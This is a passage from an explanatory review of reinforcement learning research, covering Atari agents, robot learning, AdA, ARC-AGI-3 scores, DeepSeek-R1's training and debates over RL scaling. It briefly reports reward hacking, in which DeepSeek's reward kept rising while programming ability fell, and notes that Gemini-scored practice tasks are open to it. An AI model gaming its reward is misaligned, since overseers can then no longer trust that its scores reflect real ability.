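The Rainbow and SPR figures come from *NASDAQ* (2026), the DreamerV3 figures from Burchi and colleagues, and the figures for both versions of BBF from Feigenbaum and colleagues. EfficientZero is a variant of MuZero that learns more from each step. Its second version has the highest median here, so the best agents now beat the human reference score in more than half of the games.

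BBF is a Q-learning agent with a large network. MeanQ-BBF averages the value estimates of five such networks, which cancels some of their errors. This raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96 but took eight times as much computation. Making a single network about five times as large took 14 times as much and lowered the score to 0.72. All three agents made only two updates per step to save computation, although BBF does better with eight.

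#### What the human comparison hides

A few easy games can dominate the mean human-normalized score. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), random play scores 0.1 in Boxing and a person scores 12.1, so DreamerV3's score of 82 counts as 6.8 times human performance. In Alien, where a person scores 7,128, DreamerV3's 1,118 points count as 0.13. The average of the two is about 3.5, even though DreamerV3 is far below human level in Alien.

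The human scores come from a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours. In one respect, the comparison understates how well the agent learns, because the tester already knew what ladders, keys and enemies were, while the agent started with random parameters and had to learn even to recognise objects.

In other respects, the comparison favors the agent. With two updates per step and batches of 32, an agent trains on each moment about 64 times. Researchers have also spent years tuning their methods on these games, and the two hours don't include that experience. The tester's scores are also far below the best human scores. A better test of learning speed would use new games and give people and agents the same chance to prepare.

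### Robots that learn on the job

Robots can't collect experience faster than real time, so they have the most to gain from using it well. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that learns partly from its own experience. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, in which people operated robots remotely.

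Demonstrations alone leave a robot poor at recovering from its own mistakes. A slightly bad grip puts it in a situation that the demonstrators never met, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake. The company's method, Recap, repeats three steps:

1. The robot does the task while people record whether it succeeds. Sometimes an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done.
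3. The policy trains on all the data, with a label on each action that shows whether it improved matters. At work, the robot always receives the label for good actions.

Suppose the value function predicts that 200 steps remain. If it predicts 120 after 50 more steps, the robot is 30 steps ahead of the forecast, so the actions were good. If it predicts 180, the robot is 30 steps behind. This comparison makes it possible for Recap to attribute a failure to a bad grip that happened much earlier. The value function learns from actual outcomes, sorted into 201 categories, so it is further evidence for training value functions by classification and without bootstrapping.

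On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Physical Intelligence's shorter account, *π*0.6* (2025), adds that the robot assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory and succeeded over 90% of the time at each stage of the tasks.

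This is good evidence that experience can improve a robot beyond its demonstrations, but people still supplied the demonstrations, judged the outcomes and corrected mistakes. The robot also improved in separate rounds of training for each task, so the results don't show that it could keep learning for years or carry each new skill over to the next task.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports a faster method that freezes the large model and trains a small actor and critic on top of it, with hundreds of updates per second. The actor adjusts the movements that the large model suggests. This is a compromise between a frozen model and one that learns throughout. After training, the robot typically took 66 steps to plug in a network cable, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for a person operating the robot. Training used only 15 minutes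 of experience but took two hours in total, mostly because the task had to be reset after each attempt.

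## Generality across tasks

Physical Intelligence's robot learned to make espresso and to fold laundry, but it practised each task in a separate round of training. Researchers often call such results "general", a word that covers three different achievements:

- A general method is one algorithm that can learn many tasks, usually with a new agent for each.
- A generalist agent performs many tasks with one set of parameters, after training on all of them.
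- An adaptable agent copes with tasks it has never trained on, without further training.

Q-learning is a general method because it works whether a corridor's exit is on the left or the right. A generalist agent could learn both corridors and tell them apart by the colour of their walls. If the walls were a new colour, an adaptable agent would walk one way and turn round if it found no exit.

AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3 (with its fixed settings) are general methods, but they don't produce generalist or adaptable agents.

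### Learning the learning rule

People designed all those methods. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, let a computer search for one instead. In TD learning, for example, people chose the target for each value estimate. In DiscoRL, the team's system, a second network called the meta-network reads a stretch of an agent's experience and outputs the targets. The search works roughly like this:

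1. Many agents play different games. Each trains its policy and its predictions towards the meta-network's targets.
2. After several updates, the system calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have changed the returns the agents went on to collect.
3. It adjusts the meta-network in the direction that raises those returns, averaged over all the agents, and repeats the process. It restarts agents from time to time, so the rule also has to work for beginners.

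The agents' predictions include lists of numbers with no preassigned meaning. After the search, these numbers carried information about upcoming large rewards and the policy's entropy in the near future. But the researchers also gave the agents an ordinary Q-function, so the search doesn't show that a computer would invent value functions unaided. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a predecessor that did find its own substitute for value functions, using toy problems.

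Disco57, a learning rule found by a search on 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games, on a scale where a person scores 1. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), this beat earlier human-designed rules. The search had used the same games, so the results elsewhere matter more. New agents using the unchanged rule outperformed MuZero and PPO on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. They also reached third place in the rankings of a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack.

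A second search added ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks. The resulting rule, Disco103, did about as well as the first rule on Atari and better on other tests, including Crafter, which neither search had used. Adding environments seems to have improved the rule. A rule found on 57 simple grid games did much worse on Atari, so the kind of environment mattered too.

Disco57 is good support for Sutton's bitter lesson, since search replaced human design in producing its learning rule. But only the rule carries over from one game to the next, so an agent using Disco57 starts NetHack with random parameters and has to learn what a wall is.

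### One network for many tasks

The best-known generalist agent is Gato, which DeepMind announced in 2022. A single network of 1.2 billion parameters played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It scored at least half as well as an expert on more than 450 of 604 tasks. But Gato learned by imitation, mostly from recordings of agents that had each trained on one task. It therefore shows that one network can hold many skills, but not that the network could have learned them all through reinforcement learning.

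Farebrother and colleagues came closer with a network that learned values for 40 Atari games by TD learning, though also from recordings of other agents. Training on several tasks together can help, as it did with Kim's largest world models, but tasks that compete for the same parameters may also cause the plateaus that Schaul and colleagues described.

### AdA

Some of the best evidence that an agent can become adaptable without training on human text comes from AdA (Adaptive Agent), which DeepMind presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA trained in XLand 2.0, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds, games and sometimes other players. Each task can have its own rules about what happens when objects meet, and the agent may have to discover them.

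Suppose the goal is to hold a black ball, but the room contains four objects and none is a black ball. One pair of them turns into a black ball on contact, and the agent doesn't know which. There are six pairs, so an agent that never repeats a failed attempt needs 3.5 tries on average. The room then resets for another trial under the same rules. An agent that remembers the answer needs one try, while one that has forgotten it needs 3.5 again on average. Improvement from trial to trial therefore measures learning separately from skill at moving around and picking things up.

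AdA's parameters don't change during these trials. It adapts through its memory, a transformer that takes in its recent observations, actions and rewards. Training maximised the total return across all the trials, so AdA could do better overall by giving up some reward in the first trial to find out how the room worked.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent early in training to learn much from. DeepMind used a curriculum that kept selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's current ability. One filter rejected tasks on which the agent scored about the same as an agent that did nothing.

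AdA improved within a few trials on 30 hand-made tasks that were new to it, about as quickly as people did. Scores on new tasks rose as DeepMind enlarged the memory network from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and larger networks gained more from additional trials. To make the larger networks work, DeepMind first trained a smaller agent and had the larger one learn from it. Drawing training tasks from a pool of 25 billion instead of 200 million also improved the results.

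AdA's results are close to what the argument for this route predicts. The agent learned from its own experience, and it handled unfamiliar tasks better as its size and the number of training tasks grew. But every new task came from the same generator as the training tasks, with the same kinds of objects and rules. AdA could work out which two objects to combine, but it couldn't have played chess or followed a written instruction.

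*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) reports that a single training run took five weeks, and offers a much faster two-dimensional version of XLand for smaller laboratories. DeepMind's later agents for three-dimensional worlds have mostly started from language models.

### Why variety may run out first

More computation helps an agent earn more reward in its training environments, but it gives no reason to prefer a policy that would also work elsewhere over one that does equally well in training. If the exit is green in every training maze, "go to the exit" and "go to anything green" earn the same return however long the agent trains. Telling them apart requires a maze with, for example, a red exit or a green wall.

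Rare rules cause a similar problem. If one world in 1,000 contains a door that opens only from the left, an agent with 100 training worlds has about a 10% chance of encountering one, however long it trains. With 1,000 worlds the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%. *XLand-MiniGrid* notes that agents like AdA need thousands of different tasks before they generalise, and that ordinary reinforcement learning agents can fail when an environment's rules or goals change slightly.

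The number of tasks can greatly overstate their variety. A generator can produce billions of tasks by rearranging objects, and one strategy may solve them all. ARC-AGI-3, a recent set of test games, used a stricter check of whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. If each game needs 100 lines of code and 100 lines can solve both, the games are probably too similar. XLand's billions of tasks might contain far fewer distinct problems by this standard.

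Truly different environments are expensive to make. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, set up a game studio to build 135 games and found that thinking of new ideas was often harder than programming them. Computers get cheaper every year but inventing games does not, so an agent's designers may run out of useful environments before computation.

### Generated worlds

World models could generate environments as well as help agents learn in them. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description, without anyone having to program its objects or physics. A person or an agent can explore that world for a few minutes.

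SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced that November, is an agent that plays three-dimensional games by viewing the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It uses Gemini to interpret instructions and reason about them. After learning from human play, it can practise without further demonstrations on tasks that Gemini proposes and scores. Google DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate, and that it could follow instructions and improve through practice in worlds that Genie 3 had just created. It still had trouble with long tasks, and its memory covered only a short stretch of play.

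These demonstrations show that agents can practise in generated worlds, but not how much an agent gains from a thousand worlds compared with a hundred, which a claim about scaling needs. A generator trained on video may also leave out whatever the video rarely shows, and any rules it gets wrong are the ones the agent trains under. Gemini's scores are also open to reward hacking.

### ARC-AGI-3

A test that resembles an agent's training will make the agent look more adaptable than it is. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games designed to avoid this by resembling neither existing video games nor one another. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels require players to combine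 what they learned in earlier ones. The foundation keeps 110 games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

The score measures how much experience an agent needs. If people typically complete a level in h actions and an agent takes a, the agent earns (h/a)² for that level, with a small bonus for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people on every level scores 25%. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. Official runs stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions as people need, so exhaustive search does not work.

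The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that for each game, at least two out of ten members of the public completed every level the first time they played it, so an ordinary person would not score 100% overall.

#### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize's *Results* lists top scores in November of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. On the standard setup, Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

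| Model | Month of 2026 | Standard setup | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write from turn to turn. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the conversation when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup at its lowest reasoning setting, far more than it scored on the standard setup at its highest, so extra reasoning at each move could not make up for losing track of the game.

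With the adapted setup at its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It needed less experience but a lot of computation. The run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

#### World models in words and code

GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own compact notation on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with moving guards, these included a route finder, a model of the patrols and a check that compared predictions with what then happened on screen.

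In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a procedure in which a language model writes a game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything it has seen so far, and uses it to plan. The procedure raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing the model's parameters.

That is impressive evidence for learning a model and planning with it. The number probably overstates the method's ability, though, because the public games are easier and the team reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. Hand-built procedures can also fail to transfer. The foundation found that one raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

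These world models are also temporary. GPT-6 Astra records what it learns about a maze in its notes, but its parameters do not change. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests adaptation within a game, as the XLand trials did, rather than the lifelong learning that Sutton and Javed want.

#### How new were the games?

A model could do well on ARC-AGI-3 after practising on thousands of generated imitations. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which used puzzles on coloured grids. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' colour code, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt had not mentioned the code.

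It is unclear how much of the jump between July and September came from practice of this kind. If OpenAI did train GPT-6 Astra on similar games, the result would be more like AdA's, an ability to adapt to new tasks from a familiar family. That is useful, but narrower than an ability to adapt to anything. The private games guard against memorising particular solutions, but are less effective against familiarity with the format.

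ARC Prize calls the results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call GPT-6 Astra generally intelligent. The games have fixed rules, no randomness and a definite way to win, and nothing changes while the player thinks. Planning worked well in board games under much the same conditions.

#### Agents that never learned from text

Agents without language pretraining did comparatively well on ARC-AGI-3 at first. StochasticGoose won a preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.6%, when language models could do very little. While playing, it trained a small network from scratch to predict which actions would change the screen. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an entry that used no training. It mapped the screens it had reached and systematically tried new actions, and it typically solved 30 of the 52 levels in six games.

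Those entries relied on an allowance of up to 96,000 actions per private game. In the game vc33, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. An agent that took 1,000 actions on the sixth level would score 0.25% for it under the present scoring rule, if the official test let it continue that long.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part of the contest that ended in December 2026, with a score of 72.56%. Entries had to run offline but could use open language models, and an earlier prizewinner was built on one with 120 billion parameters (ARC Prize, 2026). No agent trained by reinforcement learning alone appears to have come near the scores of the best language models.

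The same models are starting to do well at controlling robots, where one might expect an agent's own experience to matter most. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can control robots in tasks it was not explicitly trained for. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it beat most systems designed for robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on another robot test, Ember-0, up from a previous best of 20%. The most adaptable agents so far therefore started from human data, and AdA remains better evidence of what experience can achieve without it.

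## Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models

The best language models are the most general AI systems so far, and companies train them both on text and with reinforcement learning. If much of their breadth came from reinforcement learning, they would be strong evidence that it can produce general capability, but if it came from human text, they would mainly show that reinforcement learning can improve an agent that is already general.

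### How DeepSeek trained R1

Most leading companies say little about this training, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents one case in detail. DeepSeek started from a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. It trained a version called R1-Zero by repeating three steps:

1. The model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each, setting out its reasoning before the final answer.
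2. A program gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, plus a reward for using the right format. It checks mathematics against a known solution and runs computer code on a set of tests.
3. GRPO, which needs no critic, makes the answers that beat their group's average more likely.

Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This stage included no worked examples of long reasoning, but the model's answers grew much longer and it began to check and revise its work. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although longer answers alone would account for some of that increase.

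The training took 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the training at 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining.

R1-Zero improved mostly on tasks that a program could grade. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because they were hard to check. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and progress there was modest. R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer and followed formatting instructions poorly.

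To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek added several training stages. It trained the model to imitate thousands of examples of readable reasoning, applied more reinforcement learning, trained it to imitate about 800,000 further examples, and finished with reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
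| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The later stages hardly changed R1's mathematical ability but greatly improved its other abilities. Part of this improvement came from reinforcement learning, whose final round raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6%. But the reward for helpfulness came from a reward model, which DeepSeek used only for the last 400 steps because longer training led to reward hacking. In one test, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

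### What pretraining supplies

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy sometimes does. Suppose that a model has the same chance of success on each of its 16 attempts at a question:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 15.6% | 93% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

A model that starts at 15.6% accuracy can learn from nearly every group, while one that starts at 0.01% learns nothing from more than 99% of them. DeepSeek similarly explains that the model's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce "plausible solution candidates" for reinforcement learning to choose between. DeepSeek also found that some of the web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned some of its reasoning from them indirectly.

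When DeepSeek tried the same training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their accuracy on AIME barely improved, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Pretraining also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics during pretraining reached 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. That model came out before the first commercial reasoning model, so it is better evidence than R1-Zero that long reasoning can develop without examples to copy.

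Smaller models did better by imitating a stronger model than by learning from their own experience. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6% when trained to imitate R1's answers instead. An agent can therefore benefit from another agent's experience, but the stronger model has to be trained first.

### A scaling curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tested whether the gains from this kind of training are predictable. They found that a model's pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed, followed an S-shaped curve as the computation C increased:

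R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With R₀ = 0.2 and A = 0.6, the pass rates are:

| Computation | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| C_mid | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 × C_mid | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 100 × C_mid | 0.60 | 0.60 |

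With B = 1, the first tenfold increase beyond C_mid adds 16 percentage points and the next adds only 3. Under the law for Craftax, by contrast, every tenfold increase added the same number of Elo points. Some of the difference comes from the unit, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but the ceiling Khatri and colleagues estimated for their main model was well below that, at 61%.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on another 1,000 problems from the same collection. They combined the methods that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and forecast the rest. The results stayed close to the forecast up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A larger model's results also matched its forecast, which extended from 16,000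 GPU-hours to 45,000.

The performance ceiling in reinforcement learning depends on both the training settings and the pretrained model. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, but they slowed progress at first, so the worse settings would have looked better in a short comparison. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning computation.

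These forecasts extrapolate less far than the ones for StarPilot and Craftax, which went up to 100 times beyond the data. Extra computation also went into more passes over the same problems, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if the supply of problems grew too. Success on similar problems can also be misleading, because in runs with small batches, the pass rate kept improving on the held-out problems after it had stopped improving on other tests.

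A fitted ceiling is also hard to trust until a run gets near it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted two runs with both the S-shaped curve and a logarithmic law, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the early training almost equally well. When the runs continued to nearly twice the computation, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic law, while the run also trained on programming flattened out.

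### Information per unit of compute

In a 2025 essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning on checkable answers provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining. In pretraining, a model gets something to learn from at every token, whereas in this kind of reinforcement learning it generates thousands of tokens and then receives only a signal of whether the answer was right.

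Marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, and only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time, because the result is then nearly always the same. By DeepSeek's figures, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement learning, so the marks provided at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. If each pretraining token carried just one bit, pretraining provided roughly 100,000 times as much information per GPU-hour as the marks did.

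The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, so it matters most for the long tasks that Silver and Sutton care about. An agent that works on a piece of software for a day may still get only one score at the end.

One reply is that some bits are far more useful than others. Much of the information in text concerns details such as which of two synonyms an author chose, whereas every mark concerns whether the model's reasoning worked. Training on less than a megabyte of marks raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME fivefold.

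AlphaGo Zero suggests a stronger reply, that the amount of information in rewards doesn't limit what an agent can work out by computation. It played 4.9 million games in its first three days, so the results gave it fewer than 5 million bits, yet it went from random play to beating the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. Everything about good play follows from the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and AlphaGo Zero worked much of it out by searching. The information in rewards does limit what an agent can learn about facts that computation alone can't reveal, such as whether a drug is safe.

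Designers can also get more information from each attempt. ScaleRL ignores any group of answers that are all correct or all incorrect, and it permanently drops problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the level at which performance plateaus. A reliable critic can provide still more information by scoring parts of an attempt. Ord's objection is therefore a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to need a lot of compute on long tasks, but it doesn't show that the method must stop working.

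### New ability or better odds

A small amount of information might be enough to choose between abilities a model already has, but not to create many new ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If training creates new ability, the trained model should solve problems that the original (base) model can't solve however often it tries.

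Suppose that a test has two problems, and that training makes the model much better at one and worse at the other:

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, which makes them far more useful to somebody who wants one answer. But the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and solved more of the problems given enough. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did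 extend the range of problems it could solve.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the mathematics results. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On a test of school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test, so luck is a weaker explanation for the programming results.

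Other researchers got the opposite result by training for longer. According to Khatri and colleagues, Mingjie Liu and colleagues' 2025 ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues reported that the trained model found solutions its base model could not.

#### When each side is right

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) found both patterns in the same experiments. The researchers trained models with 12 billion and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. Pass@1024 often fell on mathematics tests, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the 14-billion-parameter model had rarely solved before, Pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0% and Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%.

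The team also compared the methods that the base and trained models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's answers to that question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's programs compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which is much faster on long lists.

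This doesn't prove that the methods were new. A base model that used a method 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of not using it in any of 16 answers. The base model used binary search on other questions, so that method wasn't new. The team also proved that changing how often a model uses its existing methods is enough to raise or lower Pass@N. For example, if training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, Pass@1024 on that problem rises from 10% to 87% without any new method.

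The distinction between new ability and better odds matters less than it seems. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 25% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time. The base model could sometimes get each step right, but in practice it couldn't solve the problem. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's initial, random policy could have played a brilliant game by chance.

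The argument depends on how far training can change the odds and whether the change carries over to other tasks. The evidence that it carries over is mixed. After training on the same mathematics problems, the two models in the October study changed in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. In those experiments, reinforcement learning reliably improved the models' performance in mathematics but did not reliably improve their general ability.

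### Policies written from source code

A general model may also reduce the need for reinforcement learning on new tasks. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the source code of games and simulated control tasks to a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. The code specifies what every action does and how the game calculates rewards, so it works as an exact world model written by people. The agent read the code, wrote an ordinary program to play the game, then tested and revised it.

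These programs beat standard model-free agents on 15 of 16 tasks. This table shows five of the tasks, with success rates in percent for the first three and average returns for the last two. The targets for the step counts were an 80% success rate for the first three tasks and the score of the weakest of three model-free runs for the other two.

| Task | Model-free agent | Codex without source | Codex with source | Steps to target, fastest trained agent | Steps to target, Codex with source |
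|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | 0 | 100 | 100 | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| StarCraft, 8 units against 9 | 95 | 79 | 85 | 320,452 | 27,413 (2 of 3 runs) |
| StarCraft, defending a corridor | 0 | 94 | 99 | 2,002,383 (1 of 3 runs) | 47,744 |
| Landing a spacecraft, no wind | 228 | 291 | 290 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Two-legged walker | 209 | 236 | 296 | 633,333 | 529,773 |

The programs also did well on tasks with rare rewards, which are hard for agents that explore by trial and error. When Zhang and colleagues removed every reward except the final result from four StarCraft tasks, the trained agents never won. The programs still won every game on three of the tasks and 56% of games on the fourth.

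The programs did worse at precise movement. DreamerV3 scored higher on the two-legged walker, where Codex also saved the fewest steps. On fixed data sets for simulated running and walking, the programs averaged 60 points, compared with 81 for the best learning method. On robot-hand tasks, they averaged 17, compared with 35 for the best learning method. Rules for balance or grip are hard to write down, even with access to the simulator's code.

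Codex did almost as well without the source code on most of the 16 tasks. Having the code raised the score on eight, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. The code mattered much more in a simulated kitchen where Codex had to work from recordings and couldn't practise. On the harder of two data sets, its programs completed all four chores in 92% of episodes with the code and 3% without it. Even when the source code was withheld, GPT-6 Astra may have seen it in training, along with other people's solutions, because the benchmarks are public and most are years old.

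The step counts also leave out Codex's earlier training. The trained agents started with random parameters, while Codex started with a language model that had already learned to program, probably with the help of a great deal of reinforcement learning. The study therefore shows that a sufficiently capable model may not need separate reinforcement learning for each new task, but not that anyone could have built the model without reinforcement learning. Outside software, such as in a kitchen or a hospital, an agent has no source code to read and would have to learn the rules by observation or experiment.

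### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton's objections to language models go beyond his prediction that human data will run out. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, but an agent needs to learn what will happen. He also said that predicting the next token isn't a real goal because it doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, he argued, no output is better than another, so there is no basis for correcting the model. He further objected that language models stop learning once people start using them.

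The objection about goals is strong against a model that only imitates text, but weak against R1-Zero, which received a reward for correct answers and got better at earning it. Sutton could fairly reply that he has always said reinforcement learning produces this kind of improvement. In that case, his objection applies only to the stage of training in which a model imitates text, and not to today's models as a whole.

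Recent language models can also learn to predict what will happen, at least in small environments. On ARC-AGI-3, they inferred the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote those rules as programs and checked the programs' predictions against what happened in the games.

The strongest evidence that human knowledge does not limit what language models can achieve comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

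No human text contained this proof, so starting from human text evidently doesn't prevent a system from making a major discovery. Alpöge guided the approach, but says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result is therefore evidence of what a person and a model can do together, with the model doing much of the work.

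The proof also fits part of Sutton's view. He and Silver want agents to learn from feedback that doesn't depend on a person's judgement. Lean provides such feedback, and AlphaProof had already learned from it. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this approach. A model that proposes a new theory in medicine has no equivalent of Lean to check it for mistakes within seconds.

His objection about continual learning has held up best, since even GPT-6 Astra doesn't change its parameters when it learns a new game. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because these models have become very capable anyway.

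### What the companies have not published

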